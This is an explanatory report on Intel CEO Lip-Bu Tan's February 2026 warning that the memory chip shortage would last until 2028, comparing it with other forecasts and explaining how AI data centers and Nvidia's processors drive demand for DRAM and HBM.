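# Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan's February 2026 warning that the memory shortage will last until 2028

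## What did Lip-Bu Tan say, and which shortage was he describing?

Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, said on 3 February 2026 that the shortage of computer memory chips would not ease soon. Leading memory manufacturers had told him to expect "no relief until 2028". He attributed the shortage to artificial intelligence (AI). The data centers that run AI models use a great deal of memory, which leaves less for ordinary computers and phones.

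Tan spoke in San Francisco at the AI Summit hosted by Cisco, a maker of networking equipment. Cisco (2026) had announced in January that the event would have a live audience and a free worldwide stream. Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president and chief product officer, interviewed Tan. According to MarketBeat's *Intel Conference*, an automated but detailed account of the conversation, Patel asked what would limit AI's growth first, and Tan said memory.

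### The wording

*Intel CEO says no memory shortage relief until 2028* (Bass, 2026), from the news agency Bloomberg, quotes Tan as saying, "There's no relief as far as I know." Two key players in memory had told him "There's no relief until 2028", and he said AI was going to "suck up a lot of memory". *Cisco AI Summit 2026* (2026), a collection of remarks from the event in the trade magazine CRN, quotes him at greater length. In that version, Tan talks to "three key players", two of them "very frequently", and "they" gave him the year 2028. "They" could mean the two or all three, but Bass took it to mean two, which is the more natural reading.

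The longer version also shows that the 2028 date came from the memory makers, while Tan himself added the explanation, "I think AI sucks up a lot of memory". Summaries of the talk tend to lose this distinction. theCUBE Research's *Cisco AI Summit 2026* (2026) attributes the forecast of no relief until 2028 to Tan, while Converge Digest's *Cisco AI Summit* (2026) says his customers expect little relief for several years. Going by the direct quotations, Tan was passing on what suppliers had told him, and suppliers profit when buyers believe in a long shortage.

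In his quoted remarks, Tan did not identify the two memory makers he speaks to most. His three key players are presumably Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron Technology of the United States, which produce most of the world's working memory for computers. He also did not say how large the shortfall was or what would count as relief, which could mean falling prices, prices that stop rising, or suppliers that can fill orders on time. "Until 2028" could mean January or December of that year, and it gives the earliest date for an improvement without promising one. Bass's paraphrase was that the shortage would probably last at least two years, which from February 2026 means until early 2028 at the soonest.

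Reports differ, too, over which memory he meant. AllMind's *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan*, a machine-made summary of a news story, says he warned of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside AI processors. Bass, CRN and Quartr's *Intel (INTC) Cisco AI Summit 2026 summary* (2026), which draws on the transcript, mention memory without specifying a type. The broader reading is better. The question concerned AI, which makes HBM an understandable guess, but Tan called memory the biggest challenge for "a lot of my customers", and Intel's customers include the makers of PCs and ordinary servers, who were struggling to get other kinds of memory.

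Bass paraphrased Tan as saying that the latest platform from Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI processors, would further increase demand for memory, as would the generation after it. The latest platform is called Rubin. Constellation Research's *Intel to make GPUs; CEO Tan riffs on AI adoption* (2026) gives a blunter version of the remark, in which graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, are sucking up too much memory. GMT Eight's *Intel CEO Chen Liwu Says Memory Makers Told Him Supply Tightness* (2026) names Rubin's successor as Feynman, but the website may well have added that name, since Bass has Tan mentioning only a next generation.

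Memory was the first of several issues Tan raised. He also talked about heat, which forces fast processors to slow down, the shift from copper to optical connections between chips, and the software that manages large clusters of machines. Cisco's *Newsroom post-event recap* summarizes this part of the conversation in one line, which lists memory with cooling, connections and software and does not mention 2028. Tan also admitted a shortage of Intel's own processors. CRN quoted him as saying customers were "crying for more products", and he had not prepared enough production to supply them. The 2028 date applied only to memory. Constellation Research's list of his points for heads of corporate IT includes planning around memory as a bottleneck and preferring AI models and system designs that need less of it.

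Some accounts say Tan gave the warning at Intel's own annual summit, probably because someone misread the event's name. Cisco called it the second annual AI Summit, and Seeking Alpha's *Intel Corporation (INTC) Presents at Second Annual AI Summit Transcript* puts Intel's name before those words. Tan returned to the subject in September, when he warned that the shortage could be worse in 2027 than in 2026, as Fan (2026) reported in *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*.

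### Tan and Intel

Tan has run Intel since March 2025, after two years on its board. Cisco's *Silicon & AI*, the web page for his session, lists his twelve years as head of Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, and his chairmanship of Walden International, a venture capital firm. Intel is the largest maker of processors for PCs and a major maker of processors for servers. Processors hold very little data, so every machine with an Intel processor also needs memory, which other companies make. Intel started in 1968 as a memory business, stopped making working memory in the 1980s and later sold its storage memory business to SK Hynix. Tan has hinted at going back, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO hints at return to the memory business*. In February 2026, though, the shortage could only hurt Intel, because PC makers that cannot get or afford memory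 buy fewer processors. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, warned that scarce memory and other parts "could limit our revenue opportunity this year", above all in PCs. The market research firm IDC (2026) included both his remark and Tan's in a collection of executives' comments on the shortage.

### Kinds of memory, and how buyers pay for them

Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, is the fast working memory of computers, phones and servers. A DRAM chip stores each bit, a one or a zero, as a tiny electric charge. The charge leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep rewriting it, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash traps charge in cells that hold it for years without power. It is slower than DRAM but much cheaper per bit, and it provides the storage in phones and in the solid-state drives of PCs and servers. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron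 make both, although NAND flash has other large producers.

HBM is a form of DRAM. Manufacturers thin the chips, stack them, often eight or twelve high, and connect them with vertical wires that run through the silicon. The stack sits right beside an AI processor, and the short, very wide connection between the two carries data much faster than a link to separate memory modules could. All other DRAM is conventional, including the modules in PCs and ordinary servers and the low-power chips in phones.

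HBM and conventional DRAM are made in the same factories. Both start as wafers, silicon discs about 30 centimeters across, on which a factory forms hundreds of chips at a time. Each factory can process a limited number of wafers a month. HBM needs considerably more wafer area per bit, so a maker that switches wafers from conventional DRAM to HBM produces less memory in total. Orders of HBM for AI data centers can therefore raise laptop prices.

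Because memory chips vary in capacity, the industry measures supply in bits. Bit growth is the yearly percentage rise in the total capacity that makers supply or buyers want, and a small difference between supply growth and demand growth compounds over time. Suppose that supply and demand start out equal, and that demand then grows by 25% a year and supply by 20%. Supply falls 4% short of demand after one year and nearly 8% short after two. A memory shortage can therefore get worse even while makers report record output.

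Memory has a contract price and a spot price. Large buyers negotiate a contract price with a memory maker, usually for a quarter. These buyers include computer companies such as Dell and cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run very large data centers. Smaller buyers and traders pay the spot price for immediate delivery on the open market. Spot prices can move within days, and contract prices tend to follow at the next round of talks. Forecasters commonly give the change from one quarter to the next, which can make an increase look smaller than it is, since two successive quarterly rises of 50% bring a price to 2.25 times its starting point.

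### How the shortage grew up to February 2026

The shortage came straight after a glut. The memory market slumped severely in 2022 and 2023, and manufacturers cut production to stop prices from falling. The AI boom arrived just after those cuts.

HBM ran short first. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that SK Hynix, a major supplier to Nvidia, had sold all its HBM for that year and almost all its 2025 supply. At that point the shortage affected companies that built AI systems, and people who bought memory for PCs and phones had little reason to notice.

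That changed during 2025, as the makers gave more of their wafers to HBM and the cloud providers also bought conventional DRAM and solid-state drives for their data centers. In October OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for memory to equip Stargate, its program of giant data centers. Press reports put the possible need at 900,000 wafers a month, or up to 40% of the world's DRAM output. Some later accounts wrongly treat that figure as memory that OpenAI already consumes. It was an ambition, and the letters of intent were not orders. Still, other buyers now had to take into account a rival on that scale.

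Many buyers rushed to secure memory. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had placed open-ended orders for as much memory as suppliers could deliver, at any price. The PC maker Lenovo built up memory stocks about 50% above their normal level. Shops in Akihabara, Tokyo's electronics district, limited how much memory each customer could buy. Micron decided to drop Crucial, its consumer memory brand. Stockpiling makes sense for each company, but it deepens the shortage for everyone else. It also makes demand harder to judge, because memory makers can't tell orders placed out of fear from orders for machines that are about to be built.

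Prices rose faster as the year went on. DRAM prices reportedly rose 172% over 2025. In November alone, contract prices for some NAND flash wafers rose by more than 60%. Jeff Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, told analysts that month that the company had "never witnessed costs escalating at the current pace".

Memory prices jumped again in the first weeks of 2026. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, had expected average DRAM prices to rise by 55–60% in the first quarter. By 3 February, the day of Tan's talk, it had raised that forecast to 90–95%, as Asia Business Daily's *Intel CEO Warns of Memory Shortage Until 2028 Amid Soaring Prices* reported. It also raised its NAND flash forecast from 33–38% to 55–60%. These were estimates, with two months of the quarter left, but the revision alone was larger than the total price rise in many ordinary quarters.

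TrendForce also described tight supplies of memory other than HBM, which supports the broad reading of Tan's remark. PC shipments at the end of 2025 had beaten expectations, and most of the big PC makers were running short of memory. Cloud providers and server makers in North America and China were signing year-long contracts for server DRAM. TrendForce expected prices for both server DRAM and the low-power DRAM in phones to climb by about 90% in the quarter, a record rise for each. Memory sellers were doing very well, with SK Hynix keeping 58% of its revenue as operating profit in the last quarter of 2025, a higher share than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors.

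People who bought memory for a living therefore knew about the shortage well before Tan spoke, but not how long it would last. Another chief executive, Sassine Ghazi of the chip design software company Synopsys, had already given a date a year earlier than Tan's 2028. In late January, Ghazi told CNBC that memory would stay scarce and prices would keep rising until 2027, Digital Today reported.

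## Was the forecast well founded when he made it?

The evidence for the 2028 date was good on supply but much weaker on demand. Memory makers know years ahead when their new factories will open, and in early 2026 their schedules pointed to 2028. Neither they nor Tan could know how much memory AI companies would want by then. Most forecasts from around the same time put the end of the shortage in 2027, though several matched Tan's.

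### A second-hand date

Executives at two memory makers gave Tan the date in private, and he repeated it on stage in one sentence. The makers may have meant only one kind of memory, or assumed a certain level of AI spending, and Tan may have left that out. Nobody outside those conversations can check, because he did not name the companies.

Agreement between two makers is also weaker evidence than two independent opinions. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron sell to the same cloud providers and PC companies, and a buyer who is short of memory will ask all three for it, so the same unmet demand appears in each maker's order book.

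Tan's date matched earlier reports about two of the three companies, Micron and SK Hynix. Christopher Moore, a marketing vice president at Micron, gave 2028 in a January interview, which Zuhair reported in *Micron Exclusive* for the hardware site Wccftech. In December, screenshots of what looked like an internal SK Hynix analysis appeared online. They showed supplies of conventional DRAM staying tight through 2028, as Khan reported in *SK Hynix Warns DRAM Supply Growth Will Lag Demand Through 2028*. The leak came from a Korean YouTube channel called BullsLab, and HotHardware's *SK Hynix Reveals When Memory Crisis Could End And It's Not Soon* treats the document as plausible but unconfirmed. None of these reports identifies Tan's contacts.

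### What the memory makers knew

The makers' best information was about their own factories. In December, Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) gave mid-2027 for the first wafers from a new factory in Idaho, the end of 2028 for a second one there, and 2030 or later for supply from New York. Moore told Zuhair that the first Idaho factory would produce no meaningful output until 2028, because Micron would still have to get its tools running and customers would have to approve the chips. Micron had already brought that factory's opening forward by several months.

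Kim Jaejune, an executive in Samsung's memory business, similarly told analysts on 29 January that he expected only limited expansion of supply in 2026 and 2027, according to Jin and Yang of Reuters. PYMNTS's *Samsung Leans on AI Memory Boom to Drive Revenue* attributes this to long lead times for advanced production and a lack of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made. As far as supply was concerned, an outsider could therefore have reached Tan's date from public statements alone.

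Memory makers had good information about 2026 from their orders. Micron had agreed prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make that year, and Samsung had orders for all of its HBM. Digital Today reported that Daishin Securities, a South Korean brokerage, had used customers' purchase orders to estimate that demand for DRAM would grow by more than 30% in 2026 while production grew by 20%. For NAND flash, the figures were 20% and 17%. Even if supply had matched demand at the start of the year, those rates would leave DRAM nearly 8% short and NAND flash 2.5% short after a year, and the market was already short. Estimates of supply growth varied. Micron expected industry shipments of both kinds of memory to grow by around 20%, while IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) put supply growth at 16% for DRAM and 17% for NAND flash.

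These orders are much weaker evidence about 2028, and they probably overstated demand even for 2026. Nanya, a smaller Taiwanese DRAM maker, said its customers were overbooking, according to a summary from the trade paper DigiTimes that NewMaxx (2026) reposted in *Nanya expects memory shortage through 1H27 amid surging demand*. In *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 26*, a report for the market research firm Counterpoint, Hwang (2026) also attributes part of the gap between supply and demand to panic buying. If a PC company needs 100 units and expects to receive 60% of whatever it orders, it will order about 167. The memory maker records demand for 167 units, but the company will cut its order to 100 once it trusts the maker to deliver in full.

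The memory makers' forecasts for the years after 2026 depended on their customers' plans for data centers. Micron expected yearly HBM sales across the industry to grow from about $35 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2028, which is more than the entire DRAM market was worth in 2024. It had previously expected sales to reach $100 billion in 2030. A revision that large shows that expectations about AI were rising quickly and were not very reliable. If AI companies cut their spending in 2027, the shortage could end even if no new factories opened.

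### What the makers gained from fear of scarcity

Buyers who expect a long shortage accept higher prices. In early February, Hwang (2026) wrote that suppliers were putting off contract talks until after the Lunar New Year because they expected to get higher prices by then. Tobey Gonnerman, president of the chip distributor Fusion Worldwide, told Reuters that makers could "dictate price, terms, etc more than ever". Samsung's chip business had just earned a record quarterly operating profit of 16.4 trillion won (about $11.5 billion), up 470% from a year earlier. Micron's DRAM revenue had risen 20% in a quarter while its shipments grew only slightly, so nearly all of the increase came from prices.

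The 2028 date was especially useful for selling long-term agreements, because customers have more reason to commit to several years of purchases if they expect the shortage to last until 2028 than if they expect it to end in 2026. Micron was negotiating multiyear contracts at the time, and Tom's Hardware described Micron's customers as worried about long-term access to memory and lining up for the contracts.

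The memory makers had some reasons not to exaggerate. Samsung also sells phones, and its mobile profit fell 10% in the same quarter as memory grew more expensive. Long shortages also help new competitors. Zuhair asked Moore whether Chinese suppliers were taking Micron's share of the consumer market, after reports that the PC company HP might start buying from CXMT, a Chinese DRAM maker. Micron also acted as if it believed its own forecast, raising its planned capital spending for the fiscal year from $18 billion to about $20 billion. Self-interest probably made the makers more willing to talk about 2028, but it didn't affect the factory schedules.

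### What Tan stood to gain or lose

Tan had weak results to explain. On 22 January, in Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), David Zinsner forecast first-quarter revenue of $11.7–12.7 billion, down from $13.7 billion the quarter before. He attributed the weak quarter mainly to Intel's own factories. Intel had used up its spare stock, and the extra server processors it had started making would not be ready until late in the quarter. He mentioned memory only in his full-year outlook, as a risk to PC sales. A shortage lasting until 2028 would give Intel an outside explanation for poor PC sales for two more years.

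That is weak evidence that Tan exaggerated. Chief executives do not usually want investors to expect two bad years in their main market, and at the same event he admitted that Intel had prepared too little production of its own. Nish Neelalojanan, a senior director of product management at Intel, was less gloomy. He said laptop makers had enough parts in stock for nine to twelve months, according to TechSpot's *Laptop makers have about a year of memory stock*, though he also joked that anyone who could predict the memory market would be rich by now. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) found PC makers broadly short of DRAM, which is hard to reconcile with his reassurance.

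Intel also had a new interest in memory. On 2 February, it signed an agreement with SAIMEMORY, a subsidiary of the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank, to develop a new type called Z-Angle Memory (ZAM). SoftBank (2026) announced the deal the next day, when Tan gave his talk. SemiMedia's *Intel warns memory shortages may last until 2028* (2026) reports the deal alongside his warning and describes ZAM as a possible alternative to HBM. Fear of a shortage might help to sell ZAM, but the partners did not plan to bring it to market until fiscal 2029, after a shortage that ended in 2028 would be over.

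### Other forecasts of the time

The memory makers were more guarded on their earnings calls, where misleading investors can have legal consequences, than Tan's contacts had been. Micron said in December that supply would stay tight beyond 2026, and its head of operations repeated this in January, in Bloomberg's *Micron Says AI-Driven Memory Crunch Is ‘Unprecedented’* (2026). SK Hynix had told investors in October that HBM would be scarce through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). On its January call, it said it expected its DRAM inventory to shrink further in the second half of 2026 but gave no end date for the shortage, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Flags Ongoing DRAM Tightness in 2H26, NAND at Similar Levels* (2026).

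Sassine Ghazi of Synopsys made a forecast close to Tan's. CNBC's *Memory chip shortage to last through 2027, semiconductor boss says* reports that he expected the shortage to continue through 2026 and 2027, which makes 2028 the earliest year for relief, as in Tan's forecast. Digital Today gave his end point as 2027, which makes the two forecasts look further apart.

Market researchers were becoming more pessimistic. In January, Cori Masters, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, expected the shortage to last until 2027 (Masters (2026), in *4Q25 Semiconductor Supply Chain*). A month later, Masters (2026), in *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, expected DRAM to stay tight through 2030, with no real rebalancing of supply before 2028. IDC still expected the shortage to last until 2027, but with more confidence. In December, its worst case for 2026 was a fall of 8.9% in PC sales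 and 5.2% in smartphone sales. By late February, IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) forecast falls of 11.3% and 12.9%.

The table lists the main forecasts by date. The entry for the Swiss bank UBS comes from the investment platform Longport, which compared it with the SK Hynix leak.

| Date | Forecaster | Memory covered | How long the shortage lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | UBS, in Longport | Memory generally | Until the first quarter of 2027 |
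| December 2025 | SK Hynix (unconfirmed leak), in Khan | Conventional DRAM | Through 2028 |
| 17 December | Micron | DRAM and NAND flash | Beyond 2026 |
| 18 December | IDC | DRAM and NAND flash | Possibly well into 2027 |
| 21 January 2026 | Nanya, in NewMaxx | Memory generally | Through the first half of 2027 |
| 22 January | Gartner, in Masters | Memory and storage | Until 2027 |
| Late January | Ghazi (Synopsys), in CNBC | Memory generally | Through 2027 |
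| 29 January | Samsung, in Jin and Yang | Memory generally | No end date; little new supply in 2026 or 2027 |
| 3 February | Tan, in Bass | Memory generally | Until 2028 |
| February | Counterpoint, in Hwang | Memory generally | Until at least 2026 |
| 24 February | Gartner, in Masters | NAND flash; DRAM | Through 2027; through 2030 |
| 26 February | IDC | DRAM and NAND flash | Likely well into 2027 |

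Tan's date was later than most of these forecasts, though not by much if he meant the start of 2028, which is about six months after Nanya's date and the same as Ghazi's. If he meant the end of 2028, only the SK Hynix leak and Gartner's February DRAM forecast went as far. Several of the shorter forecasts are compatible with his because they give only a minimum, such as "beyond 2026" or "at least 2026".

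A few people expected a much earlier improvement. According to Particle.news' *SK Hynix Leak Warns of DRAM Shortages Through 2028*, Edward Crisler of Sapphire, which makes graphics cards, said in December that prices would stabilize in about six to eight months, around the summer of 2026. But prices could stop rising while memory was still scarce and expensive.

Most published reactions to Tan's remark agreed with it. theCUBE Research said it fitted its own prediction, but it had predicted only that constraints would last well past 2026. Three days after the talk, *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) said that prices were nowhere near their peak and that the boom could last longer than readers expected. In early March, *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27* (Hwang, 2026) named 2028 as the likely turning point. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because analysts get much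 of their information from the same makers and buyers that Tan talks to.

### How to tell whether relief has come

Tan did not define relief, and the forecasters used the idea in different ways. Three tests make his prediction possible to check:

1. The price test: contract prices fall from one quarter to the next.
2. The delivery test: buyers receive the memory they order.
3. The recovery test: prices return to near their level before the shortage.

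The price test is the easiest to apply, because TrendForce publishes estimates of contract prices every quarter. On the eve of Tan's talk, it expected record increases, with PC DRAM at least doubling in price within the quarter. Neither smaller increases nor a plateau would pass the test. IDC thought prices would climb more slowly in the second half of 2026 but still climb, and TrendForce expected contract prices for both DRAM and NAND flash to rise through 2027. IDC's Jitesh Ubrani expected at most a plateau before late 2027, according to another DigiTimes summary, which NewMaxx (2026) reposted in *Memory supply bottlenecks to drive PC price hikes and spec reductions*.

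Deliveries bear more directly on Tan's complaint that memory was holding his customers back. In January, TrendForce relayed a report that most phone and PC brands could secure only 50–70% of the memory they had planned to buy for the year. Large module makers, which assemble chips into memory sticks for PCs, were getting 30–50% of the chips they had asked for. Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of demand from its key customers, and SK Hynix said most of its customers were struggling to secure supply, as Asia Business Daily reported.

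Those percentages can mislead, because a company that receives 60% of an inflated order may have everything it needs. Buyers may also receive their full orders only because they have ordered less. IDC expected some phones that would have had 12 gigabytes of DRAM to come with 8 instead, and if enough brands do that, suppliers can fill every order without making any more memory. The largest customers may also receive their full orders before the shortage ends, because they have long-term agreements. The best evidence that it has ended will be ordinary PC and phone brands getting the volumes they wanted before it began.

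The recovery test is by far the hardest to pass. Aigazine, citing Counterpoint, puts the price of a 64-gigabyte server memory module at about $255 in the third quarter of 2025 and $450 in the fourth. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Prices Surge Up to 90% From Q4 2025* (2026) reports that memory prices rose another 80–90% in early 2026. If this module kept pace, it cost $810–855, and its price would have to fall by about 70% to return to $255. If "near" the old price means within 25% of it, or below about $320, getting there would take five consecutive quarters of 20% declines. This is a lenient target, because DRAM prices had already risen earlier in 2025. IDC's February forecast did not show prices returning to 2025 levels within the period it covered.

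Tan's date is also open to interpretation. He would be wrong on any reading if buyers were receiving full orders by the middle of 2027. If they first received them in March 2028, he would be right if he meant January and too pessimistic if he meant December. A shortage that lasted into 2029 would not strictly contradict him, since he gave only the earliest date for relief, but it would be bad news for anyone who had planned around 2028.

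DRAM and NAND flash could also recover at different times. In February, Gartner forecast that they would recover three years apart. Daishin estimated that demand in 2026 would outgrow supply by more than ten percentage points for DRAM but only three for NAND flash. Tan said only "memory", but he attributed the shortage to demand from AI, and the gap was wider in DRAM, which includes HBM. If NAND flash became cheap in 2027 while DRAM stayed scarce, the more important part of his forecast would still hold.

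## Why does AI need so much memory?

Tan's explanation for the shortage, that AI was using up the supply, is convincing. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, needs memory for the model itself and more for every conversation it handles. Much of that memory has to be high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because slower memory can't supply data as fast as the processor can use it.

### The model and its record of each conversation

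A language model is a set of billions of numbers called weights, or parameters, which its developer sets by training it on text. The processor uses them to produce every word of an answer, so they stay in fast memory as long as the model is running. Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 140 gigabytes, nearly nine times the working memory of a 16-gigabyte PC. Training takes several times as much memory, because the computers also store a correction for each weight and running averages of earlier corrections.

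Many newer models use a lot of memory for the amount of arithmetic they do. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into groups, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion at a time (DeepSeek-AI, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4*). This saves arithmetic, but all the experts must remain in memory (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*), because the model may need any of them for the next piece of text. Even at half a byte per weight, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fill 800 gigabytes.

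A model also needs memory for each conversation. It handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. To produce each new token, it uses two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key, which determines how relevant that token is, and a value, which carries its content. Keys and values don't change once the model has computed them, so it stores them instead of recomputing them for every new token. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with each token that the user or the model adds.

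The model computes separate keys and values in each of its layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and in several parallel units, called heads, within each layer. The size of the cache for one conversation, in bytes, is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value, and the head dimension is how many numbers each contains. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and it normally stores each number in two bytes. The cache therefore takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. A token is about four letters of English, so the cache is about 80,000 times larger than the text it records. A conversation of 131,072 tokens, or about 100,000 words, needs 42.9 gigabytes, as Patel and Singh also report.

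All users of a model can share one copy of its weights, but each needs a separate cache, except for any opening text they have in common. The formula in *Stream2LLM* (2026) therefore multiplies the cache by the number of simultaneous requests. A hundred users with full-length conversations would need 4.3 terabytes of cache, about 30 times the size of the weights. Most conversations are much shorter. At 4,096 tokens, each cache takes 1.3 gigabytes, and a hundred take 134 gigabytes, roughly the size of the weights.

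Conversations are getting longer, though, mainly because of two changes in how people use AI. The first is reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. By June 2026 the average output had reached 30,000–40,000 tokens per question and was growing more than fivefold a year, according to Nvidia data in 卜's *AI推理如何创造新的内存需求* ("How AI inference creates new memory demand"), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. At Llama's rate, one answer of that length takes 10–13 gigabytes. The second is agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools and keep the results of earlier steps in the conversation. Elmeleegy (2026), in *More Performance From Every Byte* on Nvidia's blog, puts the upper end for such tasks at 3 million tokens, which would take nearly a terabyte to store at Llama's rate.

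### Why memory limits the speed of answers

A model processes the user's prompt all at once. The processor fetches a weight from memory and applies it to thousands of tokens, so its arithmetic units stay busy. Writing the answer is much less efficient, because each new token depends on the one before. For a single user, the processor has to fetch every weight it needs, use it for one token, and fetch it again for the next.

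According to Nvidia's specifications, its current AI processor, Rubin, can read 19.2 terabytes a second from its HBM and perform 4,000 trillion operations a second at two-byte precision. Reading Llama's 140 gigabytes of weights therefore takes 7.3 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token requires about two operations per weight, or 140 billion in all, which Rubin can perform in 0.035 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

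AI companies avoid most of this waste by serving many users together, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for everyone. For the hundred users with short conversations, the weights and caches add up to 274 gigabytes, which just fits into one Rubin processor's 288 gigabytes. Reading it all takes about 14 milliseconds and yields a hundred tokens, so the processor produces about 7,000 tokens a second, compared with fewer than 140 for a single user. These figures are upper limits that ignore other delays, but they show why AI companies pay so much for HBM capacity. Each extra cache that fits lets the same processor serve another paying customer. Only three users with full-length conversations would fit. *Gossamer* (2026), a paper on cache compression, identifies HBM capacity as the factor that quickly limits the number of simultaneous requests.

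Sharing does not reduce the reading of caches, because the processor must read each user's own cache to generate that user's next token. The total reading also grows faster than the conversation does. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, distinguishes the cache's size, which grows in proportion to the number of tokens, from the total reading over a whole answer. An answer of 10,000 tokens involves about 50 million readings of earlier tokens in that answer, while one of 40,000 tokens, four times as long, involves about 800 million, sixteen times as many.

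Elmeleegy explains that once a processor is reading from memory as fast as it can, adding users slows answers for everyone, and adding HBM capacity raises costs without increasing output. To serve more people, an AI company then has to buy more processors, each with its own HBM.

### Nvidia's processors, from Blackwell to Feynman

Tan expected Nvidia's Rubin platform and the generation after it to increase demand for memory. The specifications support his expectation, but most of the increase for Rubin is in conventional DRAM.

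Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, came in two versions. The first had 192 gigabytes of HBM per processor and the second, Blackwell Ultra, had 288, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server*. Nvidia lists 288 gigabytes for Rubin too, but Elmeleegy puts the increase from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin at roughly 3%, which suggests that slightly less than the full 288 was usable in the older chip.

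Nvidia sells many of these processors in racks of 72. A Rubin rack also contains 36 central processors (CPUs) called Vera, which use low-power DRAM like that in phones. Each Vera can have up to 1.5 terabytes, three times as much as its predecessor, according to 卜. The rack holds 20.7 terabytes of HBM and up to 54 terabytes of low-power DRAM, and Nvidia's datasheet gives a total of 75 terabytes. That is nearly double the total in a Blackwell Ultra rack, which had about 39 terabytes. Most of the increase is low-power DRAM, because the amount of HBM stayed almost the same.

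| Generation | HBM per processor | HBM per rack of 72 | Other DRAM per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 192 GB | 13.8 TB | About 18 TB |
| Blackwell Ultra | 288 GB | 20.7 TB | About 18 TB |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 20.7 TB | Up to 54 TB, about 27 TB after a cut |
| Rubin Ultra (due 2027) | 1 TB as first announced | – | – |
| Feynman (due 2028) | Custom HBM | – | – |

The cut in the Rubin row came in June. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026) reported that Nvidia would halve the low-power DRAM in its Vera Rubin modules because memory makers' early plans for 2027 covered only about 60% of its needs. Nvidia planned to spread the available memory over more modules, and TrendForce saw no fall in the company's total demand. Price may also have mattered. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity* (2026), citing Wccftech, gave a GF Securities estimate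 that memory would make up about 29% of the rack's $2.1 million parts cost without the change, or about $600,000.

At the full specification, one rack contains as much DRAM as about 4,700 PCs with 16 gigabytes each. After the cut, it contains as much as about 3,000. Nvidia also describes a 100-megawatt data center with 40,000 Rubin processors, 12 petabytes of HBM and up to 30 petabytes of low-power DRAM. The total of up to 42 petabytes would equip 2.6 million of the same PCs, around 1% of the number of PCs sold worldwide in a year. AI companies are planning data centers many times larger.

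Rubin's biggest improvement was in the speed of its HBM. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026), a technical blog post from January, put the rack's memory bandwidth at 2.74 times that of the Blackwell Ultra rack. Nvidia's current figure is about 2.4 times, still a big improvement for a processor with almost the same memory capacity. This fits Elmeleegy's argument that capacity is of little use without the speed to read the data it holds. However, Nvidia has a commercial reason to play down the need for more HBM while it cannot get enough.

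Rubin Ultra was supposed to be a much larger step. At its March 2025 conference, Nvidia announced a package of four processor chips with 1 terabyte of HBM, TechPowerUp reported. Rubin has two chips per package, so HBM per chip would rise from 144 gigabytes to about 250. The final product may have less. According to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026), Nvidia began to consider simpler versions in the third quarter of 2026, including stacks of eight memory chips instead of twelve, which would cut capacity by a third if the chips were otherwise the same. TrendForce attributed this to the DRAM shortage and doubts over whether the new type of HBM would be ready on time. Several cloud providers were considering similar cuts to the processors they design themselves.

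Feynman follows in 2028, and Tan expects the shortage to last until then. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed in March 2026 that Feynman would use stacked processor chips, according to heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM*. Its custom HBM could be a modified version of Rubin Ultra's or a new generation, according to a Wccftech report that TrendForce relayed. Nvidia has not published Feynman's memory capacity, so nobody outside the company can yet say how much it will add to demand.

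These specifications show how much memory each machine needs, but total demand also depends on how many machines Nvidia sells. If memory is scarce, Nvidia can put less on each processor and sell more processors, as it is doing with the Vera modules. So a lower memory specification in 2027 would be poor evidence that the shortage was easing.

### Why HBM takes more from PCs than its capacity suggests

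HBM takes up more manufacturing capacity than its gigabytes suggest, which leaves less memory for other buyers. Micron said in December 2025 that HBM had a "3-to-1 trade ratio" with DDR5, the standard memory of current PCs and servers, meaning that the wafers that yield one gigabyte of HBM could have yielded three gigabytes of DDR5. Micron expected the ratio to rise with each new generation of HBM. In June, Manish Bhatia, Micron's head of operations, described it as more than three to one, according to S&P Global (2026).

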